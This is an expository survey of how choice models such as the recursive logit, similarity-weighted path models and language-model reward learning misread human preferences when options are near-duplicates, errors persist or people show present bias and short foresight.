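In the three-route network, let μ be the scale of the shocks at the origin and μ_b their scale at the fork. The probability of going left is 1/(1 + 2^(μ_b/μ)). This is 1/3 if the two scales are equal, 0.41 if μ_b is half of μ, and close to 1/2 if μ_b is tiny compared with μ. The model can therefore represent a driver to whom the choice between two almost identical roads matters little.

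Mai and colleagues also work through a network with two groups of three routes. Closing the most popular route raises the probability of the other two in its group by 151% and of those in the other group by 93%. In the plain recursive logit, the probability of each of the five remaining routes rises by 81%.

Borlänge has too many links to estimate a separate scale for each, so Mai and colleagues let the scale depend on a link's travel time, its link size and the number of exits at its end. They found smaller shocks on links with more exits and more expected traffic.

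The nested model treats routes as similar if they share a road and split later, but not if they split first and then merge. Suppose three equally good roads leave the origin and two of them join after a hundred metres. All three shocks occur at the same junction and are independent, so each road is chosen with probability one third, whatever the scales are. The Boltzmann-rational model has the same limitation, although it gives the separate route the expected probability of one half when the two similar routes share a road and split later.

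Correlating shocks at the same junction requires a more general model. *Recursive Network MEV Model for Route Choice Analysis* (Mai, 2015) allows the choice at each junction to follow any of a large family of *multivariate extreme value* (MEV) distributions. In the version Mai estimates, the *recursive cross-nested logit*, every pair of exits forms a group whose shocks can be correlated. To calculate the probabilities, the model adds an artificial state for each pair, as if the driver first picked a pair of exits and then one of the two. The result is a nested recursive logit on a larger network, with 31,373 states for Borlänge instead of 7,288.

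The researcher has to specify what makes two roads similar. Mai lets the correlation depend on each road's travel time, link size and number of exits, and only the number of exits made a difference. Under this specification, three equally good roads that lead to junctions with the same number of exits still each have a one-third probability of being chosen, even if two of them soon merge.

The table compares these models on the Borlänge trips. The prediction error is the average of −ln p on trips left out of the estimation, so lower is better. The last three columns show the estimated penalties divided by the penalty for one unit of travel time.

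| Model | Log-likelihood | Prediction error | U-turn | Left turn | Each link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive logit | −6,304 | 3.39 | 1.79 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| with link size | −6,046 | 3.25 | 1.48 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Nested | −6,188 | 3.34 | 1.80 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| with link size | −5,952 | 3.20 | 1.54 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Cross-nested | −5,886 | 3.17 | 2.11 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| with link size | −5,675 | 3.07 | 1.89 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

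Allowing for different scales improves prediction less than link size does, and the cross-nested model with link size predicts best. The last three columns matter more for learning what drivers value. The estimated dislike of left turns is nearly the same across the models, but the apparent dislike of each additional link is about 70% smaller in the cross-nested model than in the first. The menu effect is a likely reason for this drop. With independent shocks, a junction with three equally good exits adds 1.1μ to the value of a trip, and a fixed penalty per link can offset part of this. When the exits share part of their shocks, the junction adds less, so there is less to offset. Much of the apparent preference for routes with fewer links may therefore come from the independence assumption.

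IRL has a counterpart to these models in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), whose method recovers both the reward and a second function that may capture how the network's structure affects the demonstrator's policy. Tran and colleagues also describe models that determine the traffic on all links at once, which connects routes through the links they share. They warn that correlation can mean several things, including shared roads and lasting differences between travellers, and that a neural network can predict better without revealing which of these is present.

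### Weighting by similarity

The problem is more extreme for robots that learn from human movements. A person who moves a cup across a table can choose among infinitely many paths, and almost every path has close neighbours. Roboticists often use a softmax over complete paths, which has the same form as the recursive logit's formula for whole routes.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, divide the weight of each path by the number of similar paths. For a finite list of paths, their rule is

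$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{\exp(R(\xi)/\mu)}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi,\xi')},$$

where the similarity s is highest for paths with identical features and decreases as their features move apart. If we count the two right-hand routes as identical and the left one as unlike them, the denominators are 1, 2 and 2, and the rule gives the expected half and two quarters. Unlike the nested model, this rule works wherever the routes split.

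Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on 77 people recruited online, who chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. In a separate group, which had one good path on the left and three similar ones on the right, 41% went left. The softmax predicts 23% for this second group, while the similarity rule predicts no change from 47.5%. Only the softmax prediction differed from the observed share by a statistically significant amount.

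With 37 people in the second group, the true share could easily be 30% or 50%, so the study is much better evidence against the softmax than for the exact alternative. An observer who fitted a softmax to the second group would infer that people prefer the left path by 0.73μ, but the first group's choices imply a slight preference of 0.10μ for the right path. The false preference for the left path is therefore about 0.83μ, or three-quarters of the μ ln 3 that would result if people ignored the number of copies.

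The rule also affects how much an observer learns from each demonstration. A path in a crowded region has many good alternatives, so the softmax gives it a low probability even under the correct reward, and the observer learns little from it. A path that runs between two obstacles has few similar alternatives and can dominate the inference. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each rule, the observer did better by assuming the rule that had produced the demonstrations, so similarity weighting makes inferences worse if people choose by a softmax.

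Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm that carried a coffee mug. The true rewards were unknown, so the researchers checked whether inferences stayed consistent across different random samples of alternative paths. In one task, the arm had to keep the mug away from a laptop. The similarity rule was more consistent there for single demonstrations with samples of up to 100 paths, but the softmax was more consistent when the researchers pooled demonstrations from all 12 people.

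The observer has to choose the features that define similarity and a *bandwidth*, the distance at which two paths stop counting as alike. Bobu and colleagues set the bandwidth automatically from how densely the sampled paths are packed, not from people's judgements. The relevant features may also be unrelated to the reward. In the grid experiment, people seem to have grouped paths by which side of the obstacle they passed on, even if all they wanted was a short path. Even two routes that share 95% of their length are not near-copies for a driver if only one passes their child's school.

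### Near-duplicate answers

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train on human choices among three or more responses. A choice between two responses doesn't raise it, because there is no third response to duplicate one of them.

Xu and colleagues consider a case in which 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another. If a list contains two near-identical answers of the popular kind and one of the other, the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. A softmax fitted to these choices rates the unpopular kind higher by μ ln(4/3), or 0.29μ. If it were fitted to choices between one answer of each kind, it would correctly rate the popular kind higher by 0.41μ. Adding the near-duplicate therefore shifts the estimate by μ ln 2, or 0.69μ, the same amount as in the three-route network, and this is enough to reverse the ranking.

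They then showed this with real reward models. They asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also stood in for the human raters and picked its own answers about 70% of the time. When the training data consisted of pairs, the reward model identified the preferred answer in around 70% of test cases. When the data consisted of lists with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it did so in fewer than half. In practice, this could penalise improvement, because the more often a model produces the kind of answer people like, the more near-copies of it appear in each list, and the lower its inferred reward.

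Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting each list into pairs might help, though they note that this could have other flaws. One flaw is the Borda-count effect from pooling raters who disagree. In the earlier example, adding response C lifted B above A, the majority's favourite. Every rater placed C directly below B, as they might if C were a slightly worse rewording of B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a similar result from a simulation. The trained model almost always gave the majority's favourite when there were two options, but switched to the other one when the researchers added a third. Social choice theorists also call this a failure of IIA, but in their sense the group's ranking of two options changes. The softmax keeps the odds fixed for a single chooser, but it can still fail in this second sense when a developer fits it to a mixed group.

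In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the standard method is sensitive to near-copies even when all the data are pairwise comparisons. Their alternative gives less weight to responses that resemble others in the dataset, much as Bobu and colleagues do for paths. They prove that near-copies then have only a small effect on the learned reward, assuming that each person's reward changes only gradually with the distance between responses. For text, they suggest measuring distance between *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. Replacing an adjective with a synonym should then produce a near-copy. But if the measure also places "take this with alcohol" close to "don't take this with alcohol", the method will treat a dangerous answer and a safe one as interchangeable.

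## Independence between decisions: errors that persist

Nearly identical decisions can mislead an observer, as nearly identical options can. If a driver wrongly believes that a bridge is closed, an observer using the recursive logit treats each morning the driver avoids it as new evidence of dislike. If this happens often enough, the observer infers a strong preference against the bridge from a single mistaken belief.

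### Conditional independence

Rawat and Rust write the model's assumption about how the observed state s and the shocks ε change over time as

$$p(s', \varepsilon' \mid s, \varepsilon, a) = g(\varepsilon' \mid s')\; p(s' \mid s, a).$$

The factor g means that the next shocks depend only on the next observed state. The other factor means that today's shocks affect the driver's next state only through the action the driver chooses. Together they make up *conditional independence*, so once the observer knows today's state, yesterday's shocks contain no further information about today's shocks.

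Rawat and Rust call this independence assumption restrictive and say the reason for it is computational. It lets the researcher calculate a single soft value for each observed state. If shocks persisted, current shocks would help the driver predict later ones, so the value of a junction would also depend on the current shocks. With three exits and ten possible values for each shock, every junction would become 1,000 states.

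Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, point out what the assumption implies for prediction. If the observer already knows the reward, a person's past actions are no help in predicting the next one:

$$P(a_t \mid s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t) = \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

In one example, someone can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is the shortest. The model still confidently predicts route B for the fifth day. An observer who doesn't know the reward can learn from those four days only by revising their estimate of it until A looks better.

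### A hundred mornings

Suppose a commuter takes road A instead of road B on 100 mornings. The observer initially considers two rewards equally likely, one that makes A better by 1 and one that makes B better by 1. With μ = 1, the softmax gives A a probability of 0.731 under the first reward and 0.269 under the second. The ratio of these probabilities is e, so each choice of A multiplies the odds that the commuter prefers A by e. After 100 mornings the odds are e¹⁰⁰ to 1, or more than 10⁴³ to 1.

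Now suppose the commuter compared the roads only once, with the same Gumbel shocks, perhaps after a colleague said that road B always floods, and has followed the result ever since. The chance of seeing A on all 100 mornings is then the same as for a single morning, 0.731 if the commuter prefers A and 0.269 if the commuter prefers B. The odds are still e, so the observer should be only 73% sure that the commuter prefers A. An observer who uses the independent model becomes more certain every day without becoming more likely to be right.

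In an intermediate case, the commuter has a 10% chance each morning of comparing the roads again. The probability of 100 mornings on A is then p(0.9 + 0.1p)⁹⁹, where p is 0.731 or 0.269. The table gives the odds in favour of A after an unbroken run.

| The commuter compares the roads | After 1 morning | After 10 mornings | After 100 mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every morning | 2.7 | 22,026 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |
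| Every ten mornings on average | 2.7 | 4.2 | 336 |
| Once | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The unbroken run should make the observer doubt that the shocks are independent. If A is better by 1 and the shocks are drawn afresh each morning, the probability of choosing A on 100 mornings in a row is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. An observer who considered only these two rewards, and initially gave lasting errors even a 1% chance, would end up with odds of about e to 1 that A is better.

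But in practice the observer also estimates the size of the gap. If A is better by 5, the softmax gives the run a probability of 0.51, so the data no longer seem unlikely. The observer therefore attributes the persistence to reward and concludes that the commuter strongly prefers A.

Watching 100 commuters for one morning each would be more informative, provided they share the same reward and each formed their own opinion of the roads. If they all heard the flooding story from the same radio station, the odds fall back towards e.

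### A trip, a routine and a lifetime

Errors can persist within a single trip. Suppose a driver passes three junctions in a row, each with a turning to the same bridge, and all four possible routes are equally good. Half of drivers decide before leaving that they don't trust the bridge, so half go straight on at all three junctions. The recursive logit predicts that only a quarter will do so, because it draws new shocks at each junction. An observer who uses this model will infer that drivers dislike the bridge by μ ln 3, or about 1.1μ. This is the near-duplicate problem again, since a driver's opinion of the bridge affects all three routes over it.

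Errors can also persist across repeated trips, as they do for the commuter. The usual likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all the trips in a dataset, whether a thousand drivers made one trip each or ten drivers made a hundred each. The calculated standard errors are the same in both cases, although the ten drivers may have only ten independent opinions about the roads.

One error can affect decisions over a lifetime that have little else in common. A student who wrongly decides at twelve that they are bad at maths may drop the subject, choose a degree that doesn't require it and later turn down jobs that do. These choices are years apart and involve different options, but it would be wrong to treat them as three independent signs that the student dislikes maths.

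### Drivers who keep to one route

The best evidence of persistence on real roads comes from Lima and colleagues, who grouped each driver's GPS tracks into routine trips between the same two places. In about a third of these routines, the driver used only one route, although the data cover 18 months. Where drivers used several routes, they usually had a clear favourite. The median Gini coefficient was 0.6, where 0 means the driver used all the routes equally and a value close to 1 means one route accounted for nearly every trip.

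Drivers favoured one route more strongly in routines they repeated often, particularly those with more than 20 trips. Lima and colleagues take this as a sign that drivers adapt and settle on a route. But the correlation of 0.48 comes from comparing frequent routines with infrequent ones, so it doesn't show that individual drivers settle on a route over time.

A driver can keep to one route under conditional independence if he has a strong preference and small daily shocks. The conflict arises when a researcher fits one set of weights to everybody. In the Borlänge data, the recursive logit gave held-out trips a geometric mean probability of about 3%. If the shocks were new every day, a driver who took such a route today would have only about a 3% chance of taking it again on the next trip. The comparison with Lima and colleagues' results is rough, because they studied other cities and counted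 similar tracks as one route. But the difference is so large that much of what the model treats as noise is probably stable from day to day.

The stable part is not necessarily error. In about 34% of routines, none of the driver's routes matched any of the routes, at most three, that the online service suggested. Those drivers may have overlooked a better road for months, or they may like the one they take.

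### Noise that arises before the choice

GPS tracks don't show where in a driver's thinking the noise arises. The recursive logit adds it at the end, when the driver compares the finished values of the options. Noise that enters earlier, while someone is still forming a judgement, can affect every decision that relies on that judgement. The evidence on this comes from laboratory tasks, which are much simpler than choosing a route.

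In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) showed people sequences of 2 to 16 cards with tilted patterns, at about three cards per second. Each sequence came from one of two or three decks with different typical tilts, and participants had to say which. Noise in the final choice would be the same size however many cards people saw, whereas noise in interpreting the cards and adding up the evidence would grow with each card.

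The variability of people's answers grew almost in proportion to the number of cards. In a model with several sources of noise, the inference itself accounted for 89% of the variability in one experiment and 96% in another. The final choice, which is the only source of noise in the recursive logit, accounted for about 5% and 3%.

Every sequence in these experiments required a new judgement, so the errors could still have been independent from one answer to the next. Drugowitsch and colleagues therefore ran a third experiment in which they showed each sequence twice without telling participants. People contradicted themselves less often than they would have if all the noise had been new each time. The researchers estimated that stable biases, such as giving too much weight to the latest cards, caused 33% of the error with two decks and 37% with three; the rest was mostly new noise.

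This seems to support the independence assumption, but a stable third is enough to do a lot of damage. If a share ρ of the variance of someone's error is the same every time they face a decision, then averaging n repetitions is worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 1/3, a hundred repetitions are worth 2.9, and no number of repetitions is worth more than 3. Observing the person in different decisions helps more, as long as the bias doesn't push all of them in the same direction.

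Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, studied how people choose between a familiar option and one they could explore. Random noise accounted for up to 86% of the variability in exploratory choices, and deterministic responses to what people had seen accounted for more than 14%. If 14% of the error variance in a repeated decision were stable, observing the decision any number of times would give no more information than about seven independent observations.

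Errors also persist when people learn values from experience. Suppose a driver's estimate of a road moves a tenth of the way towards each new experience, with some noise in every update. A mistake in today's update will still be 90% of its original size tomorrow and 48% after a week. A hundred days of choices based on such estimates provide about as much information as six independent choices. A softmax at the moment of choice can't reproduce this, because its noise is drawn anew for each choice.

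Another laboratory study, *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, separates noise in learning from variability in the final choice. In one condition, people chose more variably but learned more precisely than in the others. A single noise scale μ can't represent both changes.

The card task provides less support for the idea that past choices influence present ones. Participants leaned slightly towards the deck that had just been correct, although the correct deck was random, but not towards the deck they had just chosen. This tells us little about commuting, because participants had no reason to form a habit when the right answer changed unpredictably and the screen showed it after every choice.

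### Adding memory to the state

The model assumes that errors are independent only given the state, so a researcher can restore independence by expanding the state to include whatever persists between decisions, such as a habit or a belief.

To model a habit, the researcher can record which road the driver took yesterday and add a bonus to the reward for taking it again. If two roads are equally good, μ = 1 and the bonus is 3, the driver repeats yesterday's choice 95% of the time and stays on the same road for about 21 days on average. An observer who leaves out the bonus and watches for three weeks may well see only one road used and infer a strong preference for it. If the model includes the bonus, the same observations provide very little evidence about which road is better.

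The researcher still has to decide what the bonus means. If it represents the effort of reconsidering the route, a self-driving car can ignore it, since the car does the reconsidering. If it represents the driver's enjoyment of familiar streets, the car should take it into account.

Beliefs are harder to include because the observer can't see them and has to infer both what the driver believes and wants from the same behaviour. The number of states also grows very quickly. If a driver may believe that each of 20 bridges is open or closed, there are more than a million combinations of beliefs for every junction.

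### Lasting differences and correlated shocks

Another approach is to let drivers differ from one another in lasting ways. In a *mixed recursive logit*, each driver n has their own reward weights β, drawn once from a population distribution g and used for all of that driver's trips. The likelihood of the driver's trips σ₁, …, σ_T is

$$L_n = \int \Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\sigma_t \mid \beta)\Big]\, g(\beta)\, d\beta.$$

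The product is inside the integral, so a hundred trips by one driver count as information about one draw from the population. This prevents a few frequent travellers from making the researcher overconfident about the average driver. This approach takes more computation because each trial value of β requires its own soft values. For the 466 destinations in the Borlänge data, approximating the integral with 100 draws and solving for each destination separately requires 46,600 solutions per likelihood evaluation.

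When the mixed model is used to learn what one driver wants, its more basic limitation is that it treats every persistent influence on the driver's choices as part of their taste. For the commuter who believes the flooding story, it estimates weights that favour road A, and each further morning of data makes those estimates more certain.

Researchers can instead keep the reward fixed and allow the shocks to be *serially correlated*, so that today's shock resembles yesterday's. The likelihood then requires an integral over the whole history of shocks. For 100 mornings with two roads, this integral has 100 dimensions, one for each morning's difference between the two roads' shocks.

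Rawat and Rust describe two ways of dealing with this. Reich's (2018) method calculates the likelihood recursively instead of all at once, but Rawat and Rust say such methods are still burdensome. Imai et al. (2009) and Norets (2009) introduced Bayesian methods that simulate the hidden shocks along with the unknown reward weights, which avoids the integral and allows distributions other than the Gumbel.

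These methods can correct an observer's overconfidence, but they can't determine whether a very persistent shock is an error, because a shock that never changes affects choices in exactly the same way as a fixed difference in reward.

### One deviation for a whole policy

Laidlaw and Dragan keep the softmax but apply it to whole policies. In their *Boltzmann policy distribution*, a person draws one policy and keeps to it, and the probability density of policy π is

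$$p(\pi) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{J(\pi)}{\mu}\right),$$

where J(π) is the expected total reward from following π. A separate base distribution sets how much weight each policy has before rewards come in. In the experiments, Laidlaw and Dragan chose one that favours policies with little randomness in each state. The observer starts from this distribution and updates it after every action. For the person who walked to work by route A for four days, the updated distribution predicts route A on the fifth, with no change to the reward.

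There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to turn a few random numbers into a policy. The training favors policies that earn high reward and differ from one another. To predict a person's next action, a second network learns to infer which policies would produce the person's actions so far.

The first test used simulated people who carried apples around an obstacle. Each had a usual direction and followed it between 50% and 100% of the time. The policy distribution did better than the maximum entropy policy even for people who chose a direction at random on every trip. Those people never turned back halfway, but the maximum entropy policy always gives some probability to turning back.

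The main test used recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The reward was known, and the task was to predict each player's next action in three kitchens. The maximum entropy policy, which Laidlaw and Dragan call Boltzmann rationality, was no more accurate than random guessing in any of them. The policy distribution adapted to each player from less than three minutes of play, yet it was almost as accurate as a network trained to imitate recordings of other players. Some players repeatedly took the same poor action in the same situation. The policy distribution learned to predict that action, while the maximum entropy policy kept predicting a different one.

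Laidlaw and Dragan also trained programs to play alongside people. They tested the programs with a simulated partner built from human data, and those that had practised with partners from the policy distribution did better than those that had practised with the maximum entropy policy. Giving the programs a memory of their partner's earlier actions made little difference. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that the programs with memory may have been hard to train, but given this result, practising with varied partners could explain the improvement just as well as adapting to one partner's habits could.

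The prediction results are strong evidence that people's deviations persist within a game, but only indirect evidence about reward learning, which Laidlaw and Dragan leave to future work. They argue that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known can't recover the right reward from behaviour. This claim is slightly too strong, because errors that persist within each person may still average out across many people.

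An observer also can't take a noise scale estimated from single choices and use it for whole policies. Suppose the commuter has only two policies, always taking road A and always taking road B. Because the commuter picks a policy once, the odds in favour of A don't grow with the number of mornings the observer sees. But J adds up the rewards from all the mornings, so over 100 mornings the policies differ by 100. With μ = 1, the odds are already e¹⁰⁰ after the first morning, and they are e only if μ is 100. The observer therefore needs separate evidence about how carefully people choose their routines.

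### Demonstrators who are still learning

Some errors persist for a while and then fade as the person learns. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work on human error in IRL, including the policy distribution, assumes that the person's policy stays fixed. They study an observer watching someone who is still learning what is good, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The viewer learns how enjoyable each film was, but the observer sees only which films the viewer chose.

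The first assumption is only that the learner has *no regret*, meaning that its average loss compared with always taking the best action shrinks to zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as the learner by assuming that the learner's latest action is the best one. But the observer can't work out how much better that action is than the others. Someone who always takes the same action has no regret whether that action is the only good one or all the actions are equally good. If a driver's favourite road closes, a machine that has learned only that this road was the best can't work out which road to take instead.

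The observer can learn more if the learner makes softmax choices based on estimated values that approach the true ones quickly enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can then recover the rewards of a single repeated choice, up to a constant, from the logarithms of how often the learner has taken each action. They also prove a version for problems with several states, in which the observer recovers the long-run values of the actions. The observer has to know μ, and the guarantee is weaker when the learner rarely takes some actions.

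Suppose road A is better by 1, but the driver starts out believing that B is better by 1. The driver's error about the gap is 2 on the first day and shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. With μ = 1, the driver's average choice frequencies imply a gap of about 0.62 after 100 days and 0.87 after 1,000. The early mistakes still bias the estimate, but by less as the days accumulate.

The proof assumes that the learner's estimates converge. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the softmax isn't itself a model of learning or exploration. The commuter who heard that road B floods, and so never tries it, may never find out that the story is false. The guarantee then doesn't apply, however many mornings the observer watches.

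## Errors with a direction: present bias, false beliefs and short foresight

If some commuters wrongly believe that road B floods and others believe something equally false about road A, their mistakes partly cancel, and an observer who watches enough of them can still learn which road is better for them. This fails when most commuters err in the same direction. The recursive logit model assumes they don't, because it draws the shock for every option at a junction from the same distribution.

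Suppose two routes take equally long, but all drivers believe that the one over the bridge takes eight minutes longer than it does. At four minutes per unit of reward, they undervalue the bridge by 2, and with μ = 1 only 12% of them cross it. In general, if people misjudge the value of option a by b_a and the value of option c by b_c, their choice frequencies satisfy

$$\mu \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(c)} = (v_a - v_c) + (b_a - b_c).$$

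The observer calculates the left-hand side and treats it as the difference in value, so the whole misjudgement ends up in the inferred reward. In this example, the observer concludes that drivers dislike the bridge by 2 units. With a million drivers instead of a thousand, the observer would get the same wrong answer with a smaller standard error.

### A smaller reward on the way to a larger one

Errors can also have a direction when people know all the facts. For example, a walker might be on a path with a reward of 6 and, one step further along, a reward of 10. Taking either one ends the walk. The walker values a reward t steps away at its size divided by 1 + t, a rule called *hyperbolic discounting*.

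| Steps to the smaller reward | Value of the 6 | Value of the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

The walker prefers the reward of 10 all the way along the path, but takes the reward of 6 on reaching it. An observer whose model lacks this *present bias* sees the walker stop one step short of the larger reward and concludes that the smaller one is worth more. If the walker's choice on arrival is a softmax with μ = 1, the walker stops 73% of the time, and an observer who assumes no discounting infers that the smaller reward is worth 1 more than the larger one, when it is actually worth 4 less.

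The ordinary discount factor γ can't fix this. With γ = 0.5, the 10 is worth 5 to someone standing at the 6, which fits the choice on arrival. But each further step away halves both values, so the model predicts that the walker prefers the 6 from any distance. A machine that used this model to book for the walker in advance would choose the 6, although the walker would ask for the 10.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes someone who buys a gym membership and then doesn't exercise. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after exercising has a reward of 30. Under hyperbolic discounting, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the time of purchase, so the person buys. Exercising is then worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. No exponential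 discount factor γ makes this sequence optimal, because going home without buying would have saved the fee. An observer who assumes exponential discounting and perfect choice has to conclude that the person finds owning the membership rewarding in itself.

Exponential discounting, where a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its size, is the only kind that never makes preferences reverse as the rewards get closer. Experiments suggest that people's preferences do reverse. Many would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but when the 30th day comes, some of them take the $100 instead of waiting another day for the $110.

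Reversals also leave it unclear which choice a helper should support. The walker wanted the 10 for most of the walk and the 6 at the end. Skalse and Abate point out that under hyperbolic discounting there is no longer a single sense in which one policy is better than another. Favouring the 10 because it is larger, regardless of the delays, requires a judgement about which of the walker's two preferences to trust, and the walker's behaviour does not settle that.

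### People who see temptation coming

Present bias leads to different behaviour depending on whether people know they have it. Evans and colleagues modelled both cases. Their planners choose by a softmax over

$$Q_d(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[Q_{d+1}(s',a')\big],$$

where d is how far in the future the action lies and k is the strength of the discounting. The two kinds of planner differ in how they predict their own next action a′. A *naive* planner expects to weigh rewards later as they look from here. A *sophisticated* planner knows that on arrival d will be zero again, and predicts the action accordingly.

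If a second path avoids the 6 and reaches the 10 in five steps instead of four, the naive and sophisticated walkers choose differently. The naive walker expects to reach the 10 by the short path, which would be worth 2.0, so it takes that path but stops at the 6. The sophisticated walker foresees that it would stop there, which makes the short path worth only 1.5, so it takes the long path, worth 10/6 ≈ 1.7. Both walkers have the same rewards, but an observer without a model of present bias would conclude that the naive one prefers the 6 and the sophisticated one prefers longer paths.

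Evans and colleagues built a program that works backwards from such behaviour. It calculates how probable many combinations of rewards, beliefs, discounting strength, noise scale and type of planner are, given the observed actions. They tried it on a map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. A walker heads for the café by the shortest route, reaches a donut shop on the way, and goes in. This makes little sense whichever food the walker prefers, because the other donut shop is closer to the start. The program inferred that the walker either made very noisy choices or was a naive planner. If the walker was naive, the café had to be worth more than a donut, or the walker wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that the walker could resist the donut.

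In another case, a walker takes a long route to the café that avoids the nearby donut shop. The walker may be avoiding temptation. But the route also leads towards the noodle shop, which is closed, so the walker may have wanted noodles and not known. In that case the noodle shop has a high reward even though the walker never eats there. A softmax model that assumes correct beliefs can't infer this, because nobody with correct beliefs would walk to a closed shop for noodles.

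One walker ate donuts on two of three trips and went to the café on the other. From these trips, the program inferred a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café. Without present bias, the model inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café trip as noise. When Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of high noise, the probability that the walker preferred the café rose, because the program then attributed more of the behaviour to temptation.

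Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with human judgments, because the walker was fictional and had no real preferences to check them against. In the first experiment, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had chosen the café before. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the two unusual routes. In the second, 71 people did not have this information and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, and the program agreed with them on the three most likely explanations for each route. In the third, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54% thought the walker preferred the café.

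The judges split 27 to 23, so a different 50 people might well have favoured the donuts. The result does count against the idea that people assume someone's most frequent choice is what that person values most. It is weaker evidence that the program is right, since the judges may share a mistaken folk theory of temptation. Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard than human judgement.

### Planning that stops early

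People with present bias give too little weight to rewards they foresee. People also fail to foresee some rewards, but the driver in the recursive logit looks ahead across the entire network.

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) tested how people plan when looking ahead is hard. Their 46 volunteers moved between six positions on a screen. Each position had two exits, each with a known gain or loss, and the volunteers had to plan two to eight moves. Some exits brought a large loss but made a later gain of 140 possible. Many volunteers stopped considering a sequence of moves when it reached a large loss, so they did not take the later gain into account.

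The researchers varied the size of the large loss between groups. In the group where it was 140, there was always an equally good sequence without the loss, so stopping early didn't reduce earnings. In the groups where it was 100 or 70, stopping early did reduce earnings, but the volunteers did it to much the same extent. In the best-fitting model, 40 of the 46 volunteers were more likely to break off planning after a large loss than at other points. In 91% of choices, this model gave the higher value to the action the volunteer chose, compared with 77% for a model in which people always plan to the end.

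An observer who assumes full planning will mistake this habit for a strong dislike of losses. Someone who overlooks a gain of 140 behind a loss of 100 behaves like someone who sees both but weighs the loss as 240. Huys and colleagues checked whether such a dislike could explain their data. They found that volunteers did weigh losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but also broke off their planning. A helper needs to tell the two apart, because a person who overlooked the gain would be glad to hear about it, while a person who minds a loss of 100 as much as 240 should avoid it.

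Volunteers in the same experiment also made an error unrelated to foresight. One position often led to the large gain, but only if the volunteer had another move left. On the last move, going there lost 20, while the alternative gained 20. Volunteers still went there about 40% of the time, apparently because the position had been rewarding before. A softmax fitted to these final moves would put the two outcomes only 0.4μ apart, so the volunteers' attraction to a familiar position would look like near-indifference between winning and losing.

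How far people look ahead also varies with skill and circumstances. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a two-player game in which the goal is to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. They fitted a model that searches through possible continuations, drops unpromising ones and sometimes overlooks a feature of the position. From this model, they estimated that players thought four to six moves ahead. They caution that players plan the later moves only loosely, and that the estimate is lower if the model stops searching once more searching is unlikely to change its move.

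Over five sessions, 30 players improved by about 90 points on the rating scale used in chess. In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of these points and fewer oversights for 46. Players also planned more deeply with 20 seconds per move than with 5, but they didn't play better, because in the model they also made more oversights. A behavioural model with short foresight can't give each person one fixed number of planning steps, because the right number changes with practice and time pressure, sometimes with no visible effect on performance.

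Short foresight can be a sensible way to save effort. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, describe human planning as efficient because it concentrates on relatively few options. But an efficient shortcut can mislead an observer just as much as a careless one. Looking only a few steps ahead favours early rewards, so an observer who assumes full foresight will overestimate how much people value them.

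### The way there and the way back

Games show how people plan when the goal is known. On real streets the goal is partly unknown, but the recursive logit makes a prediction that doesn't depend on it. In the model, the odds between two routes depend only on their total rewards. If every street has the same reward in both directions, each route's total is the same on the way back, and so are the odds. For example, if two routes without loops connect the same two places, and 70% of the people who use either of them take the first one on the way out, 70% should also take it on the way back, whatever the size of the shocks. The prediction doesn't hold for drivers, because a left turn on the way out is a right turn on the way back and some streets are one-way, but these differences should matter less to pedestrians.

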